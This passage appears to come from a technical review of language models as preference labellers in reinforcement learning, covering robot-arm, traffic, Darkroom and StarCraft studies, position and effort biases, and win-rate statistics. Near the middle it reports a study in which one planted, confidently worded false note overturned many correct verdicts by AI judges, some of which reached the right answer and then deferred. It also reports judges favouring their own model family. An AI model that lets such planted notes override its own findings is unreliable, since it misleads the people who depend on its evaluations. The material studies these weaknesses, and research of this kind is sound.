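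For each pair of segments, Gemini, Google's model, received the first, middle and last frames of both segments and a short description of the task, such as "to open the drawer". It first described and compared the two sequences, then chose a label in a second query that included its comparison. One frame per segment showed too little of the movement, and 30 frames made the queries much slower. With three frames, 10,000 comparisons took about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds each.

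Luu and colleagues could check the labels because the simulator also supplies the true preference. They trained one policy on Gemini's labels and another on the true ones:

| Task | Gemini's labels that match the true ones | Success rate with Gemini's labels | Success rate with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Plate Slide | 81% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
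| Door Open | 70% | 70.9% | 85.0% |

Random guessing between two options would be right half the time, so 70% label accuracy is modest. On average, policies trained with Gemini's labels had a success rate of 70%, against 78% with true labels and 52% for a policy that only imitated the recordings. The effect varied a lot between tasks. With about the same label accuracy, the policy for Drawer Open lost 2 points and the policy for Sweep Into lost more than 18.

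Three frames might work for some MAMuJoCo tasks. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the last frame would often show the failure. A HalfCheetah episode runs for all 1,000 steps, so the three frames are about 500 steps apart. A fast run and a slow one could then look alike, particularly if the camera follows the robot. Frames a few steps apart, with marks on the floor, would show speed better.

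Images can also show what a text description of a battle omits, such as positions and movement. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses recorded videos of StarCraft battles, with green circles for the allies and red circles for the enemies. The model uses the videos to evaluate how well the team plays on a map, then selects the next map for training. It evaluates one set of policies at a time, so it doesn't produce preference labels. A researcher could, however, put two such videos into one prompt to get a label, and the videos could show details such as a Marine standing in a corner.

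### Stating priorities in a traffic study

A one-line script needs an agreed measure of success. When two goals conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026), a language model applies that trade-off from a written description. A single controller sets the lights at a simulated four-way junction, so this is not a team problem, but the prompt is more elaborate than O-MAPL's and shows what a fuller template can do.

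The prompt begins with the objectives and the user's overall goal. In one experiment, the objectives were to let as many vehicles through as possible and to emit as little carbon as possible. The overall goal was to lower the environmental impact while reducing traffic only marginally, if at all. A template then turns each segment into sentences about the current light, the density and queue in every lane, the number of vehicles that passed and the grams of carbon emitted.

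The language model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, summarises how each segment in a pair does on every objective and on the overall goal, then compares the two. It then labels the pair 1 or 2 to show which segment is better, or 0 if it is unsure or finds no difference. Zhao and colleagues discard the pairs labelled 0 and fit a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula. They train the controller on that reward and collect new labels every 5,000 steps as the controller improves.

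They compared the controller trained on LLM labels with three controllers trained on ordinary rewards. It learned more slowly at first, but after about 40,000 steps it did better than the two rewarded for traffic alone or for low emissions alone. It did slightly worse than the third, whose reward was a weighted sum of both. Traffic was similar, but emissions were about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 for the weighted-sum controller. Zhao and colleagues had tried nine settings to find the best weights for that sum, a step the LLM labels made unnecessary.

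The descriptions contain the number of vehicles and the grams of carbon, the two quantities in the weighted sum. A script could therefore have labelled the pairs too, once someone had chosen the weights. The language model's advantage here is that a user can write "only marginally" instead of choosing weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the wording of the user's goal matters by changing only the goal and keeping traffic the same in all four directions. When the goal was balance, the junction's two roads had almost equal throughput. When the goal was to prioritise the north–south road because of buses, that road's share of throughput rose to 58%. When the goal was to ensure high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles, its share rose to 77%.

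This is good evidence that the instructions determine the labels and, through them, the policy. It also shows that rules written in English are hard to tune. Nobody chose 58% or 77%, and a city that wanted 65% would have to guess at a wording, train a controller and check the result. With a weighted sum, the user can at least adjust a weight slightly.

Zhao and colleagues report about 20,000 labels per training run, at a cost of 10 to 20 cents for 1 to 2 million tokens. That is 50 to 100 tokens per label, too few for two descriptions of the junction and a written analysis. The true cost was probably still only a few dollars.

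### Pairs without a preference

Language models often give a third answer. In the traffic study, 44% of the labels were 0, which left about 11,200 of 20,000 pairs for training. Zhao and colleagues had selected the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. Such pairs are useful to label but probably harder than average.

The third answer can mean that two trajectories seem similar or that the pair is difficult to judge. O-MAPL's #0 and the traffic study's 0 each cover both cases. Two victories with the same survivors and the same length are equal by the prompt's criteria. Other battles may be impossible to compare because the text lacks the necessary information, even if one was much better.

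Two papers handle the third answer differently from Zhao and colleagues. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) describes a method in which a language model compares two trajectories written as text and returns 0 if the first is better, 1 "otherwise" and 2 if they are equal. The wording is careless, because an equal pair also fits "otherwise". *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which compares routes through a maze, stores a missing preference as a label split evenly between the two routes. This label works like the tie in B-Pref. It is correct for an equal pair, but it teaches the reward model something false if the labeller couldn't tell which route was better.

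Luu and colleagues compared discarding the pairs that Gemini labeled equal with training on them as ties. Gemini labeled 3% of pairs equal in Drawer Open, about 10% in Door Open, 11% in Sweep Into and 36% in Plate Slide. When they discarded these pairs, the success rate was between 1.4 and 5.2 points higher, with the largest gain in Plate Slide. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, so no single one is conclusive, but the success rate was higher in all four tasks.

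Bui and colleagues do not explain what they did with the #0 answers for O-MAPL, whose binary labels cannot represent an undecided pair. They report 2,000 pairs for every SMAC task, which is also the number of queries they paid for. Either GPT-4o rarely answered #0, or they kept those pairs in some form, or they counted the 2,000 before removing them. How they handled these answers could affect label quality, particularly on maps where most battles end in similar defeats.

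Discarding undecided pairs probably also removes the closest comparisons. The remaining labels then mostly separate clearly good play from clearly bad play, and a team that already wins most of its battles can learn little from them.

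## Checks of LLM labels against a known answer

The simplest check of an LLM annotator is to count how often its labels favour the trajectory with the higher return. Luu and colleagues did this for Gemini's labels on pairs of robot-arm clips and found that 69% to 81% were right. Other checks have found accuracies from 58% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the pairs and prompts, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which were used.

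### Counting visits in Darkroom

The perfect score comes from Darkroom, a game in which one agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns a point for every step it spends on the goal square. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, gave language models two lists of the squares that an agent had visited, along with the position of the goal, and asked which trajectory was better. The prompt left out the rewards but contained the rule for earning them. It also contained the criteria for choosing:

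- if both trajectories reach the goal, choose the one with the higher reward;
- if only one reaches it, choose that one;
- if neither reaches it, choose the one more likely to earn reward if the game continued, for example because it ended closer to the goal.

Four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did poorly. Dong and colleagues say the models could not accurately count visits to the goal square, but give no accuracy figures. Given the same prompt, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, matched the true reward on all 100 randomly sampled pairs.

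Dong and colleagues credit this to tools. Their sample answer includes a short Python snippet that counts the goal square in each list of 100 squares and finds 68 visits in the first and 71 in the second. With a gap of three, a model that missed four visits in the second list would choose the wrong trajectory. (The sample is labelled ChatGPT and shows 26 seconds of thinking, so it may come from a different model than GPT-4.1.)

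In Darkroom the return is the number of visits to the goal, so the Python snippet that counts visits is itself the return rule. The language model turned English instructions into a correct script, which helps anyone who can't write one, but the script produced the label. The test is therefore little evidence of how well a language model labels pairs that no simple script can label.

The sample is also small. A model that was wrong on 3% of pairs would still get 100 out of 100 about once in 20 attempts. The perfect match also suggests that the sample contained no pairs in which both trajectories fail to reach the goal. The returns in such a pair tie at zero, but the prompt asks for the trajectory that ended closer, so the labels would not match the reward. These pairs are common early in training, when the policies are bad.

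### Invented labels early in training

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this early stage in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. They trained a simulated robot arm on eight tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as pressing a button or opening a door, and collected labels from GPT-4o-mini while the policy was learning. Each training run was limited to 2,000 queries. Each query contained two 10-step clips, written as the coordinates of the gripper, object and target at each step. They prompted the model to analyse whether the clips differed and then answer 1 or 2, or 0 if it was unsure or saw no significant difference.

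Tu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with those of a scripted teacher that always favours the higher reward. When they asked about each pair once, the labels matched on only 58.2% of pairs, and the policy stayed poor throughout training. In one of their examples, the gripper drifts upwards in the first clip, moves left and backwards in the second, and never gets near the button in either. The scripted teacher can still choose between such clips because their rewards differ slightly. GPT-4o-mini often chose one too, but without any real basis in the clips. Tu and colleagues call these hallucinated labels.

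Two changes made the labels more accurate. The first was to ask about every pair again with the clips in the opposite order, and to keep the label only if both answers favoured the same clip. This raised the accuracy to 64.8%. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini write an imaginary clip that starts from the same position as the real one and does the task better. The two clips are then added to the training data as a pair, with the imaginary clip marked as preferred. With both changes, the accuracy of the labels on real pairs reached 72.3%.

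The second gain came from the policy, which improved with the imaginary clips and then produced clips that were easier to tell apart. The LLM's judgement didn't improve, because the question about real pairs stayed the same. An LLM annotator's accuracy therefore changes during training, and accuracy measured on good trajectories will overstate its accuracy on bad ones.

The results for four of the tasks, averaged over five training runs, are:

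| Task | Both changes | Without the second query | Without imaginary clips | Pairs discarded with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 72.3% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
| Door Open | 65.2% | 60.1% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| Door Unlock | 71.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 34.1% |
| Handle Pull | 67.7% | 61.1% | 65.9% | 37.4% |

The second query raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points but meant discarding more than a third of the pairs. About 1,270 of the 2,000 pairs would have kept a label, and roughly 30% of those labels still contradicted the reward. Tu and colleagues also tried storing the discarded pairs as ties, but this made reward learning worse, in line with what Luu and colleagues found for Gemini.

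Some of the remaining contradictions may be harmless because, as Tu and colleagues point out, the scripted teacher's choice between two similar clips may not match a person's. Reporting accuracy separately for small and large gaps in return would be more informative, since a labeller that is wrong only on near-ties does much less damage than one that makes the same number of mistakes on clear cases.

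On Drawer Open, Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger GPT-4o. Its labels were more accurate, and it labeled more pairs equal, which suggests fewer invented preferences, but it cost about 20 times as much per token. Another remedy is to avoid hard pairs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SPEAR* that vision-language models often give no preference between robot clips that look alike, so their method selects pairs that are easier to distinguish before querying the model. This saves queries but, like discarding undecided pairs, loses the close comparisons.

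### Asking in both orders

Tu and colleagues reversed the order of the clips because language models have position bias, which means they tend to choose an option based on where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a model correctly identifies the better trajectory in 80% of pairs and always picks the first one in the other 20%. If the better trajectory comes first in half of that 20%, the model labels 90% of all pairs correctly, but there is no way to tell from the labels alone which ones were right by luck.

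If the researcher asks again with the trajectories in the opposite order, the model still picks whichever comes first in those 20% of pairs. Its two answers then contradict each other, so the researcher can detect the problem. Out of 2,000 pairs, asking once gives 1,800 correct labels and 200 wrong ones, while asking twice and discarding contradictions gives 1,600 labels, all correct.

The order matters even more if it isn't random. The same model would score 100% if a script always put the trajectory from the higher quality tier first, and 80% if the script always put it second.

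*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports a result very close to this example. It damages a copy of a good text, for instance by dropping sentences or changing numbers, so the original is better by construction. A small Qwen2.5 model compared 100 such pairs in English in both orders. Of its 200 answers, 81.5% were correct, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63 pairs. If it never answered "tie", it must have been right in both orders on all 63 of those pairs and in only one order on each of the other 37. Discarding the contradictory pairs would then have left 63 correct labels and no wrong ones.

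Asking in both orders didn't work as well in Swahili. The model was consistent on 48 pairs, and by the same arithmetic it was wrong on 8 of those. This check can't detect a mistake that the model makes in both orders.

KC's figures also show how an average can hide position bias. In English, the model was right only 7 points more often when the original came first. Under the same assumption, it chose the first text in both orders for 22 pairs and the second in both orders for 15, and these mostly cancel out in the average. Random variation between answers could also produce some of these contradictions, but a label that changes with the order is unreliable for training either way.

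*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (January 2024) reported position bias early in this line of work. In its maze experiments, GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,800 pairs of routes and chose the second route in 56% of cases and the first in 43%. If each position held the better route equally often, position must have decided at least 13% of the answers. The experiment averaged the labels from both orders, so contradictory labels became a tie.

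The maze study didn't score its preference labels against a true reward, but it did separately test whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell if a route reached the goal. On 100 routes, half of which reached it, the model was right 77 times, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Comparing two routes takes two such checks. If the errors were independent and only one route reached the goal, the model would judge both routes correctly 59% of the time, mix them up 5% of the time, and otherwise give both the same verdict. These numbers are mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old.

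Newer models still have position bias, but the amount differs greatly between them. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured it on pairs of summaries. The table covers only the pairs for which the order affected the answer:

| Model | First summary chosen in both orders | Second summary chosen in both orders | Other inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
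| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favored the second summary, much more often than the older GPT-4o-mini did, so a newer model is not necessarily less biased.

Position bias also depends on the material. *BayesJudge* used summaries, which are short. On one set of long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs. Even if it judged all the remaining pairs correctly, its accuracy would be about 61% when each pair was shown once in random order. On the robot clips, Tu and colleagues discarded only 34% to 38% of the pairs labelled by the same model. Researchers therefore have to measure position bias on the trajectories that the model will label.

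*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) found much less order bias in comparisons of software agents. Its trajectories are complete records of coding sessions, including the agent's messages, tool calls and file edits. When an LLM judge compared sessions by Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, Opus's average advantage was 0.37 to 0.51 points, depending on the criterion. The part of the score that depended on the order of the sessions was at most 0.03 points. The judge also read a separate written review of each session, which may have reduced the bias. These figures are averages over many tasks, so biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as they did in KC's test.

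Reasoning before answering also helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reasoned first scored 91% to 94% on tests of position bias and several other biases, compared with 83% to 91% for judges that answered immediately. GPT-4o labeled the O-MAPL data without reasoning first and without a second query, which would have cost about another $43 in total.

### Length, effort and confident notes

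Other biases depend on what is in the trajectories, so changing the order does not remove them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the largest test with trajectories, *Plan-RewardBench*, from records of agents that use software tools to carry out a user's request. Each model judged all 1,171 pairs in both orders.

The reference labels in this benchmark are less certain than a return, because they come from a panel of three language models that scored the trajectories. Further LLM checks removed unclear cases, and two people audited 291 of the pairs. Qwen-Plus, the best LLM judge, matched the reference labels on 70.0% of pairs, averaged over seven categories. Gemini 3 Flash reached 69.1% and GPT-5 68.5%. On the hardest planning conversations, GPT-5 scored 46% and Gemini 3 Flash 48%, but that category has only 73 pairs, too few to distinguish these scores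 from guessing.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prompt with two full trajectories is too much for the judges. Accuracy declined more gradually for models that scored one trajectory at a time.

They also describe an "effort bias". When a request needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that called tools anyway over one that answered directly. After an error, judges tended to reward an agent for trying again, even if it repeated the exact call that had failed. An agent trained on such labels could learn to make unnecessary tool calls and repeat failed ones.

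Evidence that LLM judges favour longer text is mixed. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3 percentage points, and people did so by 12.9. But *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found no such preference when a judge compared records of step-by-step reasoning. The longer record won 112 of 247 clear decisions, or 45%, although the judge did favour whichever record came second. KC defines a test that pads a trajectory with repeated steps and checks whether the judge prefers the padded version, but reports no results. The size of any length bias is therefore worth measuring for each model.

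The wording around a trajectory can also change the verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, to decide whether a software agent had completed its task. The models could run code and query databases to check, and automatic checks, such as a test suite, supplied the right answer. Adding one false sentence, which claimed that a domain expert had reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had otherwise got right.

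More confident wording had more effect, with "definitely" having the most and "might" the least. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the trajectory reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. A note that asserted a fault had far more influence than one that asked the model to check for the fault. For the two Claude models, the most common pattern was to investigate, reach the right conclusion and then defer to the expert anyway. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and they discarded some useful corrections.

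These were verdicts on single trajectories, so the size of the effect on preference labels is unknown. Still, if a researcher writes in the prompt that trajectory 1 comes from an expert policy, the model may follow the note. Its labels would then reproduce the tier rule, even in cases where the expert played badly.

Models can also favour trajectories from their own family. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between sessions by those two models. The judges disagreed on 23% of the comparisons, each preferring its own family's session in 18% and the other's in 5%. These comparisons have no known answer, so the test can't show which judge was right. This bias hardly matters for StarCraft policies, because language models don't write their trajectories, but it could matter a lot for teams of language-model agents.

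### From one agent to a team

None of these checks used a team. The robot clips contain one arm, Darkroom contains one agent, and Wang and colleagues list multi-agent settings as future work. Most multi-agent papers with LLM labels used GPT-4o, while the tests with 2026 models cover coding, tool use and text. Accuracy on single-agent data may not carry over to teams.

The most obvious problem is the length of the trajectories. At about five tokens per number, writing out even a 36-step battle in 5m_vs_6m would take about 140,000 tokens, more than four times the length at which the judges in *Plan-RewardBench* failed. The model therefore has to work from a summary, which limits how good its labels can be.

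Biases could also have different effects in a team. Effort bias might usefully count against a Marine that stands idle in a corner, but it might also count against a well-timed retreat.

Position bias is a particular danger when the model compares agents with each other. In MARS-RA, a model judges which of two robots contributed more. If the images always appeared in the same order, a model biased towards the second image would favour the same robot at every step, so collecting more labels would not average out the errors.

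LLM labels for team trajectories would be easy to check because SMAC provides the return and result of every battle. A researcher could ask the LLM to compare each pair in both orders, count the contradictions, and report accuracy separately for clear and close cases.

KC's method of damaging a good example could test how well a language model judges individual agents. A researcher could run battles with a trained team, run them again with one Marine switched off, and pair a victory from the first set with a defeat from the second. The researcher would then know which team is better and which Marine was idle, and could check whether the model picks the right battle and names that Marine.

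## Training runs that swap one label source for the other

None of the accuracy checks above used a team, so most of the evidence on LLM labels for teams is indirect. Researchers train the same algorithm twice, once on a rule's labels and once on a language model's, and compare how well the two teams play. A better team doesn't prove that the labels were more accurate.

### Nineteen StarCraft tasks

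The largest comparison of this kind is in the O-MAPL paper. For each of 19 SMAC tasks, Bui and colleagues prepared 2,000 pairs with labels from the tier rule and 2,000 with labels from GPT-4o. They trained five algorithms on each set, with four random seeds (separate training runs that start from different random values):

- Imitation copies the actions in the preferred trajectories and ignores the rejected ones.
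- IIPL applies Inverse Preference Learning to each agent separately.
- IPL-VDN works like O-MAPL, but the team's Q is a plain sum of the agents' Qs instead of a weighted one.
- SL-MARL first fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the policies on it.
- O-MAPL learns Q directly from the labels.

Bui and colleagues published the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. The win rates below come from the preprint of January 2025. They are percentages for O-MAPL and for imitation:

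| Task | O-MAPL, tier rule | O-MAPL, GPT-4o | Imitation, tier rule | Imitation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 74.4 | 79.5 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 19.3 | 20.7 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| corridor | 93.2 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 54.3 | 61.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 53.7 | 61.1 | 38.7 | 46.3 |
| protoss_10_vs_11 | 30.7 | 34.4 | 12.7 | 22.7 |
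| protoss_20_vs_20 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| protoss_20_vs_23 | 23.4 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 18.0 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 27.5 | 31.1 |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| terran_10_vs_11 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| terran_20_vs_20 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| terran_20_vs_23 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | 35.2 | 40.8 | 23.4 | 31.1 |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 34.8 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 |
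| zerg_10_vs_11 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| zerg_20_vs_20 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| zerg_20_vs_23 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 15.8 |

With GPT-4o's labels, O-MAPL won more often on 18 of the 19 tasks. The exception is zerg_20_vs_23, where its win rate fell by 2.8 points. The largest gain was 7.4 points, on protoss_10_vs_10. The other four algorithms also did better with GPT-4o's labels on average:

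| Algorithm | Average win rate, tier rule | Average win rate, GPT-4o | Gain in points | Tasks with a higher win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 25.8 | 29.9 | 4.1 | 19 of 19 |
| IIPL | 22.8 | 26.6 | 3.8 | 17 of 19 |
| IPL-VDN | 32.5 | 35.6 | 3.1 | 17 of 19 |
| SL-MARL | 24.4 | 29.5 | 5.1 | 19 of 19 |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 | 3.4 | 18 of 19 |

The choice of labels therefore mattered about as much as some choices of algorithm. IPL-VDN trained on GPT-4o's labels did slightly better than O-MAPL trained on tier labels.

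### How much of the difference is noise

Many of the standard deviations in the paper are above 20 points, several times the size of the gains. They can't be the variation across the four seeds, although Bui and colleagues describe them that way. On 6h_vs_8z, imitation with tier labels won 0.6% of its battles, with a standard deviation of 3.8. Four seeds that average 0.6% can't have a standard deviation above 1.2, even if one seed produced all the wins.

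All 38 of O-MAPL's win rates match, after rounding, a whole number of wins out of 512 battles, and the standard deviations match the spread between groups of four battles. In the 6h_vs_8z example, the 0.6% win rate corresponds to 3 wins. If those wins fall in three different groups out of 128, the standard deviation between groups is 3.8. The large standard deviations therefore seem to mostly reflect the small size of each group rather than differences between training runs.

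The number of battles is a better guide to how much luck affects the results. When a team wins about 35% of 512 battles, luck typically shifts its win rate by about 2 points and the difference between two such rates by about 3. A gain of 3.4 points on a single task could easily be luck. When the difference is averaged over 19 tasks, luck in the battles shifts it by only about 0.6 points, so it can't explain the overall gain. Results also vary between training runs, but the paper doesn't report by how much, and four seeds per task would measure that variation poorly.

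### What the labels select

The gain is probably real, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o judged the battles well. The imitation results are the best evidence of what happened. Imitation learns no reward and doesn't use the rejected trajectories, so a label only determines which recording the agents copy. Imitation still improved on every task, and by more on average than O-MAPL did.

For example, suppose again that a good policy wins 80% of its battles and a medium policy wins 50%, and that each pair contains one battle from each policy. The tier rule always keeps the good policy's battle, so 80% of the kept battles are victories. A labeller that looks at the final state keeps the victory whenever only one of the two teams won. It keeps a defeat only if both teams lost, which happens in 10% of pairs, so 90% of the kept battles are victories and the agents have better examples to copy.

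GPT-4o needs very little skill to keep a set of trajectories in which about 90% are victories, because it only has to identify which team is still alive. The return rule and the one-line health script would also keep about 90% victories. The experiment compares GPT-4o with a rule that ignores how each battle went, and almost any rule that uses the result should beat that baseline.

The returns show the same pattern. GPT-4o's labels helped imitation, which uses them only to select recordings, more clearly than they helped O-MAPL. They raised imitation's average return on all 15 SMACv2 tasks, by 0.9 points on average. They raised O-MAPL's return on nine tasks and lowered it on six, for an average gain of 0.45. On terran_5_vs_5, O-MAPL's win rate rose from 39.5% to 43.0% while its return fell from 12.8 to 12.6. Either its defeats became worse or some of the gain in win rate was due to chance.

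Bui and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-4o and the rule labelled the same pairs. They list one average return per task, which suggests a single set of recordings. But if the pairs differed, the experiment changed the battles the policies learned from as well as the source of the labels.

The paper reports no label accuracy, no agreement rate between GPT-4o and the tier rule, and no human labels. The agreement rate would be especially useful. If the two sources agreed on 95% of pairs, the whole gain would come from the 100 labels per task on which they differed, and a person could review those in an afternoon.

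### Wider gaps in the learned rewards

Bui and colleagues also offer evidence for GPT-4o's labels from the rewards O-MAPL learned. After training, they added up these rewards for the preferred and the rejected trajectories. In every task, the average total was positive for preferred trajectories and negative for rejected ones. The gap was wider with GPT-4o's labels than with rule-based labels on every task except 5m_vs_6m. They suggest that this wider gap may lead to "more decisive policy updates".

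| Task | Gap, tier rule | Gap, GPT-4o | Change in O-MAPL's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 9.3 | 8.5 | +1.4 |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 15.7 | 20.0 | +7.4 |
| terran_20_vs_23 | 17.4 | 32.9 | +1.4 |
| zerg_20_vs_23 | 9.9 | 16.3 | −2.8 |

A wide gap shows that the labels are easy to fit, but wrong labels can be easy to fit too. If GPT-4o had marked the worse battle as better in every pair, O-MAPL could probably have fitted those labels about as well, and the worse battles would have the high totals. The gaps in the table also have little relation to the results. The gap almost doubled on terran_20_vs_23, while the team gained 1.4 points, and it grew on zerg_20_vs_23, where the team got worse.

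GPT-4o's labels are probably easier to fit because they depend on health and deaths, which are visible in the recording. To predict a tier label, the model has to infer which policy was playing. This difference could also explain why SL-MARL, the only one of the five algorithms with a separate reward model, gained the most.

The gaps between learned rewards are far too wide for either label source in any case, because no labeller is as reliable as they imply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labelling error rate of 1% corresponds to a gap of about 4.6. A gap of 9.9 implies a chance of about 1 in 20,000 of the opposite label, and a gap of 16.3 implies a chance of less than 1 in 10 million.

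### Finding expert play in a mixture

The return rule is a fairer comparison for GPT-4o because it takes into account what happened in each battle. MisoDICE compares the two. Bui and colleagues used the labels to pick 200 trajectories from a mixture of 200 expert and 1,000 poor ones, then trained the team of agents to imitate the selected trajectories.

Only about 556 of the 2,000 pairs compare an expert trajectory with a poor one, so most of the labels give little information about which trajectories are expert. In about 69% of the pairs, both trajectories are poor, and GPT-4o has to judge which of two defeats was less bad.

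The MisoDICE experiments cover the same 19 tasks with several label sources. These are the average win rates:

| How the expert trajectories were chosen | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| No choice: all 1,200 treated as expert | 2.6% |
| Labels from GPT-4o-mini | 4.6% |
| Labels from the return rule | 6.4% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 7.4% |
| The true quality tiers, without preference labels | 7.9% |

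The labels clearly help, because every label source did better than no choice. GPT-4o did better than the return rule on 16 tasks, the same on two and worse on one, with an average difference of 1.0 point. GPT-4o also came close to the true tiers, which are the best possible labels of which recordings are expert.

GPT-4o's lead over the return rule is less convincing than it looks. In each set of runs, Bui and colleagues also trained a simple imitation policy on all 1,200 trajectories. By its description this policy doesn't use the labels, so it should do equally well whichever source supplied them. In fact it won 4.1% of battles in the GPT-4o runs and 3.6% in the return-rule runs, and it did better in the GPT-4o runs on 14 tasks and worse on only two. Nearly half of GPT-4o's advantage therefore also appears in a method that ignores the labels. The likely cause is some other difference between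 the two sets of runs. (If the code added the 200 selected trajectories to the pool a second time, the labels could have had a small effect on it after all.)

The same check undermines the ranking of GPT-4o and the true tiers. The imitation policy, which doesn't use the labels, won 4.7% of battles in the true-tier runs, 0.6 points more than in the GPT-4o runs. That difference is larger than the 0.5-point gap between the two label sources. The true-tier figures also seem to come from just 128 battles per task. The return rule, GPT-4o and the true tiers are too close to rank with confidence. A similar difference between sets of runs could have contributed to O-MAPL's gain, but this can't be checked because every algorithm there used the labels.

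GPT-4o-mini's result is much clearer and shows that the choice of annotator matters. Its labels led to a lower win rate than the free return rule's on all 19 tasks. They also led to a lower win rate than GPT-4o's on 18 tasks and tied on the other, with an average loss of 2.8 points.

The number of trajectories selected mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o and the rule. With GPT-4o's labels, the average win rate was 7.4% when Bui and colleagues selected 200 trajectories, the true number of expert trajectories in the mixture. It fell to 3.8% when they selected 400 and to 3.0% when they selected 50. Someone with a real collection of unlabelled recordings wouldn't know how many were expert.

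The quality of the recordings mattered most, because no annotator's labels can make up for recordings that contain little good play. O-MAPL, trained directly on GPT-4o's labels, won 38.5% of its battles on average in its own paper but only 3.9% in the MisoDICE experiments. On 5m_vs_6m, its win rate fell from 20.7% to zero. The tasks and the annotator were the same, but five out of six trajectories in the MisoDICE experiments came from poor policies.

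### Labels collected while the team learns

In both of these experiments, the recordings existed before training began. The method in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead collects new battles as the team improves and labels them during training. The team gets its reward only when an episode ends. The return rule then labels pairs of episodes, or a language model helps if the environment has features it can interpret.

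If the reward records only a win or a loss, a rule that compares final rewards can't distinguish most pairs early on. When a team wins 5% of its battles, about 90% of random pairs have equal outcomes, and in nearly all of those both trajectories are defeats. The study's rule marks the first trajectory as preferred when the rewards are equal, so the label in those pairs depends only on the order. An annotator that reads the remaining health could still tell a narrow defeat from a crushing one. This is one of the better arguments for using a language model, although a script could compare the health too. If the final reward is instead the sum of SMAC's usual points, ties between defeats are rare and the argument mostly no longer applies.

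The study's language model still uses the reward, however. It considers quantitative outcomes such as cumulative reward and success rate along with qualitative cues from the trajectories, so it could simply pick the trajectory with the larger reward. Swapping it for the rule therefore tests whether the extra cues help, but gives little evidence of how the model would do on a task without a reward.

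The study also compares different language models as annotators, but this comparison has the same problem. If all the models can read the reward, they can give similar labels without being similarly good at judging teamwork. Removing the reward from the prompt would make the comparison more informative. The method did better than its baselines on SMACv2 and MAMuJoCo, but those baselines also train the policies differently, so this result can't be credited to the labels.

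The study proves that, given sufficiently varied trajectories and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned total reward of every trajectory equals the true total plus the same constant. This constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the team learns to pursue the right goal.

Labels from a direct comparison of rewards don't satisfy the proof's assumption, because they never contain the random mistakes that the formula predicts. The frequency of those mistakes shows how far apart the returns of two trajectories are. Without them, the labels determine only the order. Suppose three battles have true returns of 12, 10 and 9, and the learned totals are 12, 11.9 and 0. The learned totals fit every label because their order is correct. Now the team has to choose between a safe plan that always earns 10 and a gamble that earns 12 or 9 with equal probability. The gamble is better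 under the true returns, with an average of 10.5. Under the learned totals, the gamble averages 6 and the safe plan earns 11.9, so the team would wrongly choose the safe plan.

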